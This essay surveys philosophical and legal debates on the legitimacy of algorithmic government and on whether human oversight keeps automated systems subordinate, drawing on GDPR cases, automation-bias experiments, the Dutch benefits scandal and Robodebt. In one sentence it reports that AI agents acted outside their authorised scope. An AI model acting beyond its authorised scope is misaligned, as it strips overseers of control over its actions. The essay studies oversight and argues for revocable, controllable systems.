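Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that opaque government is illegitimate when it leads rulers to breach duties they owe the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. He concludes that standards for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds. But a city still has duties when it uses an algorithm. If it owes an applicant reasons and buys a system that makes giving them impossible, it has broken its duty.

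### Danaher's doubts about the remedies

Morozov wanted citizens to resist such systems, even by sabotage. Danaher doubts that they could, since the technology is everywhere and people often don't notice it. He also doubts that they should, because understaffed tax agencies lose money that public services need, and software can search financial records continuously. Tal Zarsky suggests that automation could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, but Danaher does not endorse this suggestion because programmers can build prejudice into software.

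He next considers four ways to use the software while keeping people involved. One is human review, which European law has required for some automated decisions since a 1995 directive. Reviewers cannot assess a process that nobody can interpret, and if only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges will have to rely on them. Another is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants, but even the cleverest person could not follow calculations over billions of data points. A third is "sousveillance", in which citizens record officials as officials record them. This produces more data but does not make decisions easier to understand.

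The last remedy is a partnership between each citizen and an algorithm, either as a separate assistant or, far more speculatively, as part of the brain. Danaher's evidence against it comes from chess. Mixed teams of people and computers did well at the time, but strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. He fears that citizens with such assistants would follow advice without understanding it. He is fairly pessimistic, although he thinks review combined with some form of enhancement offers the best hope.

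Chatbots have made part of this remedy common. The woman on the sofa can give one her refusal letter and ask about the law and which documents to send. In 2016 she would have needed a lawyer for this useful help. But the chatbot cannot examine the model that scored her unless the city provides access, and she may not be able to tell whether the chatbot's explanation is correct.

### Equal say

Premise 5 combines several demands that philosophers defend separately. One is that citizens take part in political decisions, which Thomas Christiano defends most fully in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that people disagree about justice and that everyone's judgement leans towards the interests and experiences they know best, so nobody can reasonably expect others to accept their judgement as final. An equal vote treats citizens as equals in a way they can all see. In *Democratic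 Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) argues that citizens have a duty to obey a law in which all had an equal say, because disobeying it fails to respect the others as equals.

Leaving decisions to a machine would satisfy a bare demand for equality, since nobody would have a say. But Christiano also thinks each person has an interest in having their judgement count, and the people who build and maintain the machine would still have more influence than anyone else.

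This argument does not require a human to be involved in every decision. In earlier work, Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims while officials and experts work out the means. Software could do much of the work on means. The council could let it assess ten thousand applications, provided that citizens, directly or through representatives, chose what counts as a strong claim and could later change those criteria.

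Elected politicians also have much more power than their voters. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer representative government to monarchy or oligarchy, but is hard to reconcile with the wide discretion that officials have between elections. Anyone who rejects an AI legislator because it would deny citizens an equal say should therefore also want tighter control of ministers.

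### Reasons owed to the public

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines power as one-way control. You have power over me if you can shape my options or beliefs and I cannot shape yours. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that those who govern them have the right to do so and do it properly. He calls this a publicity requirement. Since nobody can check a decision whose basis is secret or incomprehensible, the powerful have a duty to explain their decisions.

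Explanations of automated decisions usually go to the person affected, but Lazar thinks the community is also owed an explanation, even if no applicant has complained. Telling the porter that he needed two more points may help him apply again, but it doesn't show whether the points system is a proper use of public power. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that an adequate explanation covers the rules, whether the training data are appropriate evidence, how robust the process is, and whether the system reaches right decisions for the right reasons.

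The last condition matters even when a system performs well. Suppose the housing model is accurate because it has learned that people with a certain surname tend to become homeless. Relying on surnames could be unacceptable even if the model had an excellent record.

In a lecture published as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar maintains that people can properly exercise power through algorithms if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. On his view, a city can automate decisions without involving a human in each one, but it must understand its system well enough to defend it and cannot cite a supplier's trade secrets to avoid explaining it.

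### Freedom from uncontrolled power

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere in her life at will, even if nobody ever does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his permission. Lazar, who uses a different idea of liberty, says that republicans like Pettit want to remove the possibility of interference, not just reduce the risk.

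The most direct answer to the argument that a good enough AI system may rule is that people are not free under a system nobody can stop, even if it always decides wisely. Better decisions would not change this, just as a slave does not become free when the master grows kinder.

Pettit treats domination as something one agent does to another, so a flood cannot dominate anybody. If AI systems are only tools, then only the people who control them can dominate others. If some future systems count as agents, they could dominate people themselves. Citizens need a way to stop the domination in either case, so this argument does not depend on whether AI systems are agents.

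Pettit gives citizens two roles in controlling the state. They act as authors when they elect governments, and as editors when they challenge particular decisions through courts, ombudsmen or complaints. An automated benefits office could leave both roles intact, but the power to stop the system has to be usable. A contract clause granting that power would not free anyone if the city could not pay its claimants without the software.

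Brennan, writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, lists this defence of voting among the arguments he thinks fail. A single vote almost never changes an election, so it protects the voter from very little. He is right about single votes, but Pettit's claim is about what voters can do together, and a city's voters can replace a council that refuses to switch the system off.

### Someone to question and remove

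The remaining reason to keep public authority with human decision-makers is that particular people can be held accountable. An official who answers for a decision has to appear before a council, a court or an inspector, explain herself, and face consequences if her explanation is inadequate.

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes the case of a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, who lived at home with support from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. After the state's contractor began to use a proprietary algorithm, her annual budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay at home. She sued, and the court agreed that she had not received due process. The contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given reasons specific to her case, and the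 court found no "ascertainable standards" by which to judge the cut.

The woman needed somebody who could explain the figure and had the power to change it, but that person need not have calculated it. A ministry could therefore automate the calculation and still meet her need, if it named an official who must reopen a case on request and could be dismissed for refusing. A machine cannot replace that official because, as far as anyone knows, it has nothing to lose. The official can also answer for an error that was nobody's fault.

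This ground comes closest to requiring a human at every decision, because some cases need one from the start. A prisoner seeking parole may want to persuade someone. A parent who may lose custody of a child may want someone to hear her, and a later review is a poor substitute if the child has already been taken away. Even here, lawyers disagree. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubted that there is a general right to a human decision and suggested that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

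So none of the four grounds supports requiring people to make every public decision, though the last supports requiring it for some. All four require people to write or approve the rules and to be able to withdraw them. The proposal to let the system set the city's housing rules fails on all four grounds if the council gives up the power to withdraw those rules. If the council keeps that power, the system's rules amount to proposals, even when they apply immediately.

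### Judging democracy by its results

The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects the starting point of such arguments. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that democracy is legitimate, where it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. In later work he denies that anyone has a basic right to a say. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to good results.

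On Arneson's view, accepting the equal-say argument means sacrificing the welfare of the worst off for other people's status. If an AI government would save thousands of children from poverty, it seems odd to tell those children that they must stay poor so that every adult can feel respected. His view also explains why most of us would not tolerate a perfectly equal democracy that regularly caused famine.

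On this view, the best evidence for democracy is the incentives it gives politicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy cites Amartya Sen's claim that no independent democratic country with a fairly free press has had a substantial famine. Sen argues that politicians who face elections and newspapers have reason to respond to the poor. An advocate of AI rule could answer that a system designed to prevent famine needs no such incentive. But voters can also remove a government whose goals were wrong from the start, and they would lose that protection under an AI system that could not be recalled.

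Arneson's standard compares feasible alternatives over time, not a perfect machine with an average parliament. One feasible alternative is a government that uses the same machine but lets citizens overrule it. Permanent AI rule would do better only if the citizens' power to overrule the machine did more harm than good. In some cases it might. Flint's officials overruled a model that found lead pipes, and many governments keep control of interest rates from politicians who want a boom before an election. But nobody has evidence that it would across a whole system of government over several decades, and a serious error that citizens could not correct would be very harmful.

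An instrumentalist should therefore prefer revocable systems for now. But unlike Pettit, Arneson has no objection in principle to AI rule, and better evidence could change his conclusion. People would first have to agree on which consequences are better, and the example of the housing applicants shows how hard that can be.

### Opaque officials

One can also accept the four grounds but object that critics apply them only to machines. Few citizens could explain how their tax bill was calculated. An official's stated reasons may not be her real ones, and no one can inspect her brain to check. Estlund's own example, the jury, is awkward for Danaher. English and American criminal juries deliberate in secret and normally give no reasons, yet most people think their verdicts are binding. If premise 5 required full comprehension, jury trials would fail to meet it.

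Danaher replies that reliance on experts may be our current compromise, but is not something to cherish. He also thinks data-mining could widen the gap between people who understand public decisions and everyone else. This is fair, though it implies that the machines would worsen an existing fault rather than introduce a new one.

Other safeguards can make up for a lack of reasons, as they do with juries. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand why the jury convicted them. Jurors are ordinary citizens who hear the evidence in open court, and a higher court can examine the judge's instructions. An opaque model might be acceptable on similar terms, for instance if the public could see its data and a tribunal could hear any case afresh.

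Scale also matters. Lazar observes that people could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS could now do so by telling engineers to favour one definition of fairness. An applicant who gets an unreasonable caseworker may get a better one next month, but she will face a bad rule in shared software at every office that uses it. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are especially troubling when they exclude the same people everywhere.

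The principle that people and software should meet the same standards does support one of the advocates' demands. If a city requires its software's decisions to follow published criteria and be open to appeal, it has no good reason to exempt its caseworkers' decisions.

### Voting to hand over power

Citizens might choose to be ruled by AI. Suppose a referendum asks whether the housing system should set the rules for the next thirty years, and 60% vote yes. The vote gives everyone an equal say, and the voters may have heard every reason for and against the proposal. Telling them they chose wrongly looks undemocratic.

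The vote differs from a patient's consent, because the 40% who voted no are bound as well. The majority's right to bind them comes from democratic procedure and covers many kinds of delegation. Parliaments already give powers to institutions that few voters understand, such as courts, regulators and central banks. If a legislature can let a commission set water standards, it can presumably let software set them on similar terms.

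Estlund's theory may give the advocates a stronger argument. He argues that an authority can bind people as though they had consented if it would be morally wrong for them to refuse. He thinks this is true of a good jury system in a society that has no courts. If an AI system would prevent thousands of wrongful convictions, refusing it might be wrong too. But he requires that the benefit be recognisable from all qualified points of view, and the 40% may have reasonable doubts about who controls the system.

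Binding later voters is harder to justify. In ten years, some of the 60% will have died and others will have changed their minds, while people who were children at the time of the referendum will be looking for flats. These later voters will have as much authority to decide as the first ones did. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should lapse after 19 years. Most democracies don't go that far. Constitutions bind later majorities, and Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy itself. But that clause protects future voters' power to decide, which a permanent grant of authority to a machine would remove.

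The European Central Bank is a harder precedent. Its independence rests on a treaty that the member states can change only unanimously, so voters in one country can do little about it short of leaving the union. Democracies have accepted this, but the bank has a narrow task, its directors serve limited terms, and it must explain itself to the European Parliament. A system that wrote housing law would have a much broader task, and its replacement might come from the same supplier.

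For centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. Sulla later took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar obtained it for life. A city could follow the older practice and let any grant of authority to software lapse on a fixed date unless the council renews it. Supporters would have to make their case again, and later voters would not need to campaign to recover their own power.

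### Borrowed authority

Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance is no substitute for public authorisation. Social media gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned opinions, much like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its having so much power over public speech.

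His remedy is to have the rules for AI made by institutions whose right to make rules people already recognise, such as legislatures and agencies. He calls one version "public constitutional AI". Some developers already train their models on written principles. Under his proposal, a public body would adopt the principles openly, publish its reasons and set dates for revising them, and auditors could compare the model's behaviour with the text. He adds that participation must have real influence, because published rules and review boards that change nothing would only be for show.

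On this view, a system has only the authority the council gives it, and loses that authority if the council withdraws its approval. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, because of what the systems do, not because they have minds. They suggest that such systems gain legitimacy in a less orderly way, as people get used to delegating judgement to them. That is a weak basis for legitimacy, because people who rely on a system out of habit have never agreed to let it govern them.

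### What surveys of acceptance measure

Public opinion about automated government depends heavily on who would otherwise make the decisions. In 2024, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues reported that British respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. In 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported two experiments in which Americans rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, other things being equal. The gap could disappear if the AI offered a hearing and gave reasons people could follow. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found in 2021 that Black Americans looked more favourably on automated decisions when the alternative was a police force with few Black officers.

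In a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, 958 people in the Netherlands often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. But when Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions in another study that year, respondents rated AI poorly as the only decision-maker. They saw no difference in the quality of process or results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. All these experiments used short descriptions of imaginary cases, and people might answer differently if their own benefits or liberty were at stake.

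Abiri cites a Chinese survey experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang that shows people can accept a policy that is far from justified. Respondents considered a policy more legitimate if it followed legal form, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights, and even if the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Following legal form did not, however, give the people being censored any way to object.

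Acceptance still matters in practice, because people are more likely to cooperate with an authority they trust. A city should want to know whether its residents dislike a housing system, and why. But a poll mostly measures whether they expect the system to treat them better than the officials they know. Miller and Keiser's respondents were expressing a view of the police, which did not give software a right to police them.

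## Does human oversight keep automated systems subordinate?

Laws that try to keep people in charge of automated decisions usually place an official between the software and the citizen. The official sees what the software recommends and can correct, override or stop it. But an official with the legal power to override a housing score may still lack the time, information or confidence to use that power well.

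### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

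Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might easily avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

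The EU court did not accept this. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The EU court held that when a lender draws so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the woman could not get the explanation the law promises her, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the EU court left the German court to decide whether one did. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the EU court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

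The ruling matters for public bodies too. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner applied it the same day to AI systems that prepare decisions for people. If a housing office follows its score in nearly every case, the score may legally count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. The ruling is less help against an office whose caseworkers often overrule the score but do it badly, because the court's test is about how much the score influences decisions, not whether caseworkers improve them.

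Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

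None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls the new timetable the most important practical change.

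The Act will also not cover some of the software that matters most to citizens. It defines AI as systems that can infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. A housing score with three fixed weights would probably fall outside Article 14, even if it ranked every applicant in the country. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap because it covers automated processing of any kind.

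### Green's study of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials have discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

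Green's first main finding is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Officials in courts and child welfare agencies can already override algorithms, but much of the evidence suggests they tend to do so in the wrong cases, as many judges did in the bail research. Explanations don't reliably help. In some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Officers in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

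A further problem with telling reviewers to weigh everything relevant is that the software can change how they weigh it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. They still made the decisions, but the software had changed what they thought the decisions were about. This is close to Verbeek's account of how technologies shape what people see.

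Green's second main finding is that oversight policies make faulty systems acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who attributed the failure to a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Bryson worried that owners would blame their machines, but oversight policies also let them blame the staff who check the output.

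Courts have relied on oversight in a similar way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, while one that does raises the concerns about accuracy and due process that led the court to insist on discretion.

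Green's first finding is more convincing for forecasts than for facts. A reviewer cannot tell from a risk score whether a defendant will return to court, but a caseworker can see that a file wrongly lists a woman as childless when she has attached two birth certificates. Green himself cites a case in which oversight worked fairly well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical fault had caused some wrong scores to be displayed, and that staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. The staff also had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

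### Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out events needing a response. The computer was reliable but not perfect, and when it missed an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the computer also often followed its instructions when the instruments plainly showed it was wrong.

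Experts also follow wrong advice from automated systems. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced resisted bad advice better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, so they were wrong in more than half of the cases that oversight is meant to catch.

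Officials may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it matches a stereotype and resisting it when it does not. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this "selective adherence" by asking people to assess teachers from several pieces of evidence, including a prediction of poor performance that the other evidence contradicted. In the first study, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow it if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which the researchers suggested had made officials more alert.

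These results complicate the usual account of automation bias, because participants did not defer to software more than to people. The effect on the teacher is the same either way. An official who accepts harsh predictions about minority applicants but questions them for everyone else adds a bias that the software may not have.

Language models change the reviewer's task because they write fluent paragraphs that give reasons, and an official has to read closely to find the one false statement in a paragraph. There is still little research on how officials handle this. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024 and reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The civil servants estimated their own time savings, and the trial did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they let through.

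In the closest experiment, Jennah Gosciak and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions about food benefit rules to caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people claim those benefits. Without help, caseworkers answered 49% correctly. With suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, their accuracy rose by 27 percentage points. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, mostly because they rejected correct suggestions. On questions that caseworkers usually found easy, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two thirds.

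Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already received 20 hours of training in how to use AI. They randomly assigned the physicians to see advice from a language model that was either correct throughout or contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. Those who saw only correct advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw the flawed advice scored 73%. The study was small and tested medical diagnosis rather than decisions about benefits, but it suggests that training does not fully protect reviewers from an AI's confident mistakes.

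### When review adds errors

A reviewer who catches some errors may make the overall results worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions about housing benefit and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 70 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, so the total rises to 115.

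Review reduces errors only if *d* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In the example, *d* is 30% and *f* is 5%. With 10% of decisions wrong, *f* would have to be below 3.3% for review to reduce errors.

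The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. The table shows the same reviewer's effect on a system that gets only 2% of its decisions wrong.

| Per 1,000 decisions | System wrong in 10% | System wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Right decisions overturned | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | **115** | **63** |

The reviewer now triples the number of errors, despite being no less careful than before. In practice, a reviewer might learn to trust the better system and overturn fewer decisions, but people who rarely see mistakes also tend to stop looking for them.

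Counting errors equally ignores differences in how serious they are. If the 30 corrections prevented evictions while the 45 new mistakes each delayed a payment by a week, the agency should keep the reviewer. It could also have the reviewer look only at refusals. An agency therefore has to know which decisions its reviewers change and what happens to the people affected. If it counts only overrides, the reviewer will look diligent for making 75 of them, even though 45 were mistakes.

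Effective oversight depends as much on time as on judgement. An official who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the official can clear only 40, and the agency needs five officials to clear all 200. Checking all 1.7 million of Denmark's yearly property valuations at that pace would take 340,000 hours, and an agency that bought the software to save money is unlikely to hire the more than 200 people needed.

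Reviewers under such pressure can work very quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Because a doctor had signed each refusal, the decisions were not, formally, solely automated.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the account later. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves and keep proof of payment.

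After newspapers reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs had cheated the benefits system, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The office was already strict, and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove she had paid her full share or if a form lacked a signature. A parent who had received €20,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay the full €20,000. Officials said the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019.

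The office also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. The model scored each application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had received a high score. Staff also singled out people by nationality themselves when they suspected organised fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

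In some investigations, the tax authority stopped payments to every parent who used a particular childminding agency and then asked them for evidence. It labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. Families ran up debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that it had acted unlawfully in one of these investigations and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act.

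Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and several journalists eventually exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long checked the incomes that benefit recipients reported against their tax records. When the two did not match, an official looked into the case and could ask the employer for pay records. In 2015 the government decided to automate most of this work to recover more money. The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was fully under way by 2016, and the agency went from about 20,000 interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

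The calculation behind it was simple. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records show income for a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the next 13 fortnights. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year and treat A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights as undeclared income. The agency would write telling her to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find them, the agency would use the average to calculate her debt. It could then pass the debt to private collectors or take it from her tax refund.

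Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The agency kept sending letters and did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement and found that the state had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

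A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

### Which faults a reviewer could have caught

People often cite the two scandals together as warnings about algorithms. Much of the harm came from elsewhere, as the table shows.

| Source of harm | Netherlands | Australia |
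|---|---|---|
| Software | Used citizenship as a sign of risk | Spread yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights |
| Law | Courts let the office reclaim a whole year's benefit for small faults | The law required fortnightly income, and the scheme ignored it |
| Policy | Put catching fraud ahead of fair treatment | Counted on recovered debts and made claimants disprove them |
| Management | Did not act on an internal lawyer's warning | Carried on despite legal advice and lost appeals |

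In the Netherlands, the human reviewers were part of what went wrong. Officials looked at the cases that the model selected, but they did not know why it had selected them, and they worked for an office that expected to find fraud. A more accurate model would have sent them fewer innocent families, but each family with a missing receipt would still have lost a year's benefit.

Robodebt seems to be better evidence for human oversight, because it removed the official from most cases. An official could have found the mistake in minutes by telephoning the student's employer, but only if allowed to make the call. An official instructed to treat an average as proof would have approved the debt, as the software did. The method was also simple enough for ministers and senior officials to check with basic arithmetic, and several people in the government had told them what was wrong with it.

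A case from Michigan gives a rough idea of how much ordinary human review can reduce errors. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. When the state later re-examined about 22,000 cases that the software had handled alone, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Where an official had been involved, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, review is not an adequate safeguard when nearly half of the fraud accusations are still wrong.

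Robodebt was always subordinate in one sense, because it did what the government had set it up to do and the government could have turned it off at any time in those four years. It remained under its managers' control, but not under the control of the law or the people it accused. A reviewer who answers to the same managers can hardly correct that. Reviewers also see one file at a time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons observes in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that the fault may lie in a system's aggregate effects, which nobody can appeal as they can a single decision. An official who examined only the student's file would not have known that thousands of others had received the same letter that week.

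More autonomous software makes case-by-case review even harder. An agent may take hundreds of small steps before it produces anything for an official to approve, and by then it may already have sent a letter or changed a record. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Oversight has to limit in advance what such systems can do.

### The defenders' reply

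Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of this evidence concerns bad oversight. The Dutch officials did not know why they were looking at a file, and the students in the flight simulator were not pilots. They say governments should try giving reviewers proper training, enough time, and information the software does not have before concluding that review does not work.

The evidence on training is mixed. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the doctors in Pakistan still made errors after 20 hours of it. The Dutch civil servants who avoided selective adherence may have learned from a public scandal. Changing the design of the task seems more promising. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the computer's. But participants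 disliked the designs that worked best, and an agency saves little time if its reviewers must first reach their own answers.

Contestability, meaning that people can challenge decisions that affect them, avoids some of these problems. The Australian student knew which months she had worked, and no reviewer could have learned that from her file. Because an appeal brings in new facts, it can help officials correct a larger share of errors without making them second-guess correct decisions. Katyal warns, however, that people may never discover that a biased decision has affected them. Appeals also favour claimants who have time, confidence and old payslips, and a successful appeal does not help other claimants unless the agency changes the rule. A right to be heard therefore works best when the agency must notify people clearly, carry the burden of proof and suspend the debt while it considers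 the appeal.

Green would require an agency to show, before deploying an algorithm, that the algorithm is fit for the task and that staff can oversee it as promised. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the work. After deployment, the agency would have to keep monitoring how those officials use the algorithm. Green would leave a decision mostly or wholly to a trustworthy algorithm if the decision needs little discretion, and would reject an untrustworthy algorithm if the decision needs a lot. In the remaining cases, he would keep human decision-making unless tests showed that adding the algorithm improved it. He wants a democratic body to approve the agency's justification so that the people who want to buy the system don't make the final decision.

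Defenders can accept nearly all of this, and they have at least one impressive example. In a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, more than 100,000 women had either AI-supported breast screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not include a group screened by AI alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists contributed. But it shows that a public service can test how to divide work between people and software on its real caseload.

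An agency may also keep a reviewer so that people, such as parents in custody cases, get a hearing. It should then give that as the reason and not present the reviewer as quality control.

### Trials that would settle the matter

No government has run a trial of benefits decisions on the Swedish scale. Such a trial could randomly assign ordinary files to four groups: software alone, officials alone, officials who see the software's answer first, and officials who record their own answer before seeing it. Experts who did not know how each decision had been made would establish the right answer by working through the files slowly, with access to employers and claimants. Officials would have their normal caseload, because a trial that gave them 12 minutes per file would reveal little about how they decide in an office that allows 2.4 minutes.

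Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the agency hopes review will reduce this to 8%. The trial would need about 3,200 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and somewhat more because files handled by the same official tend to have similar errors. A large agency receives that many in a few days, but it should run the trial for at least a year because Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits and other officials may slowly start approving everything.

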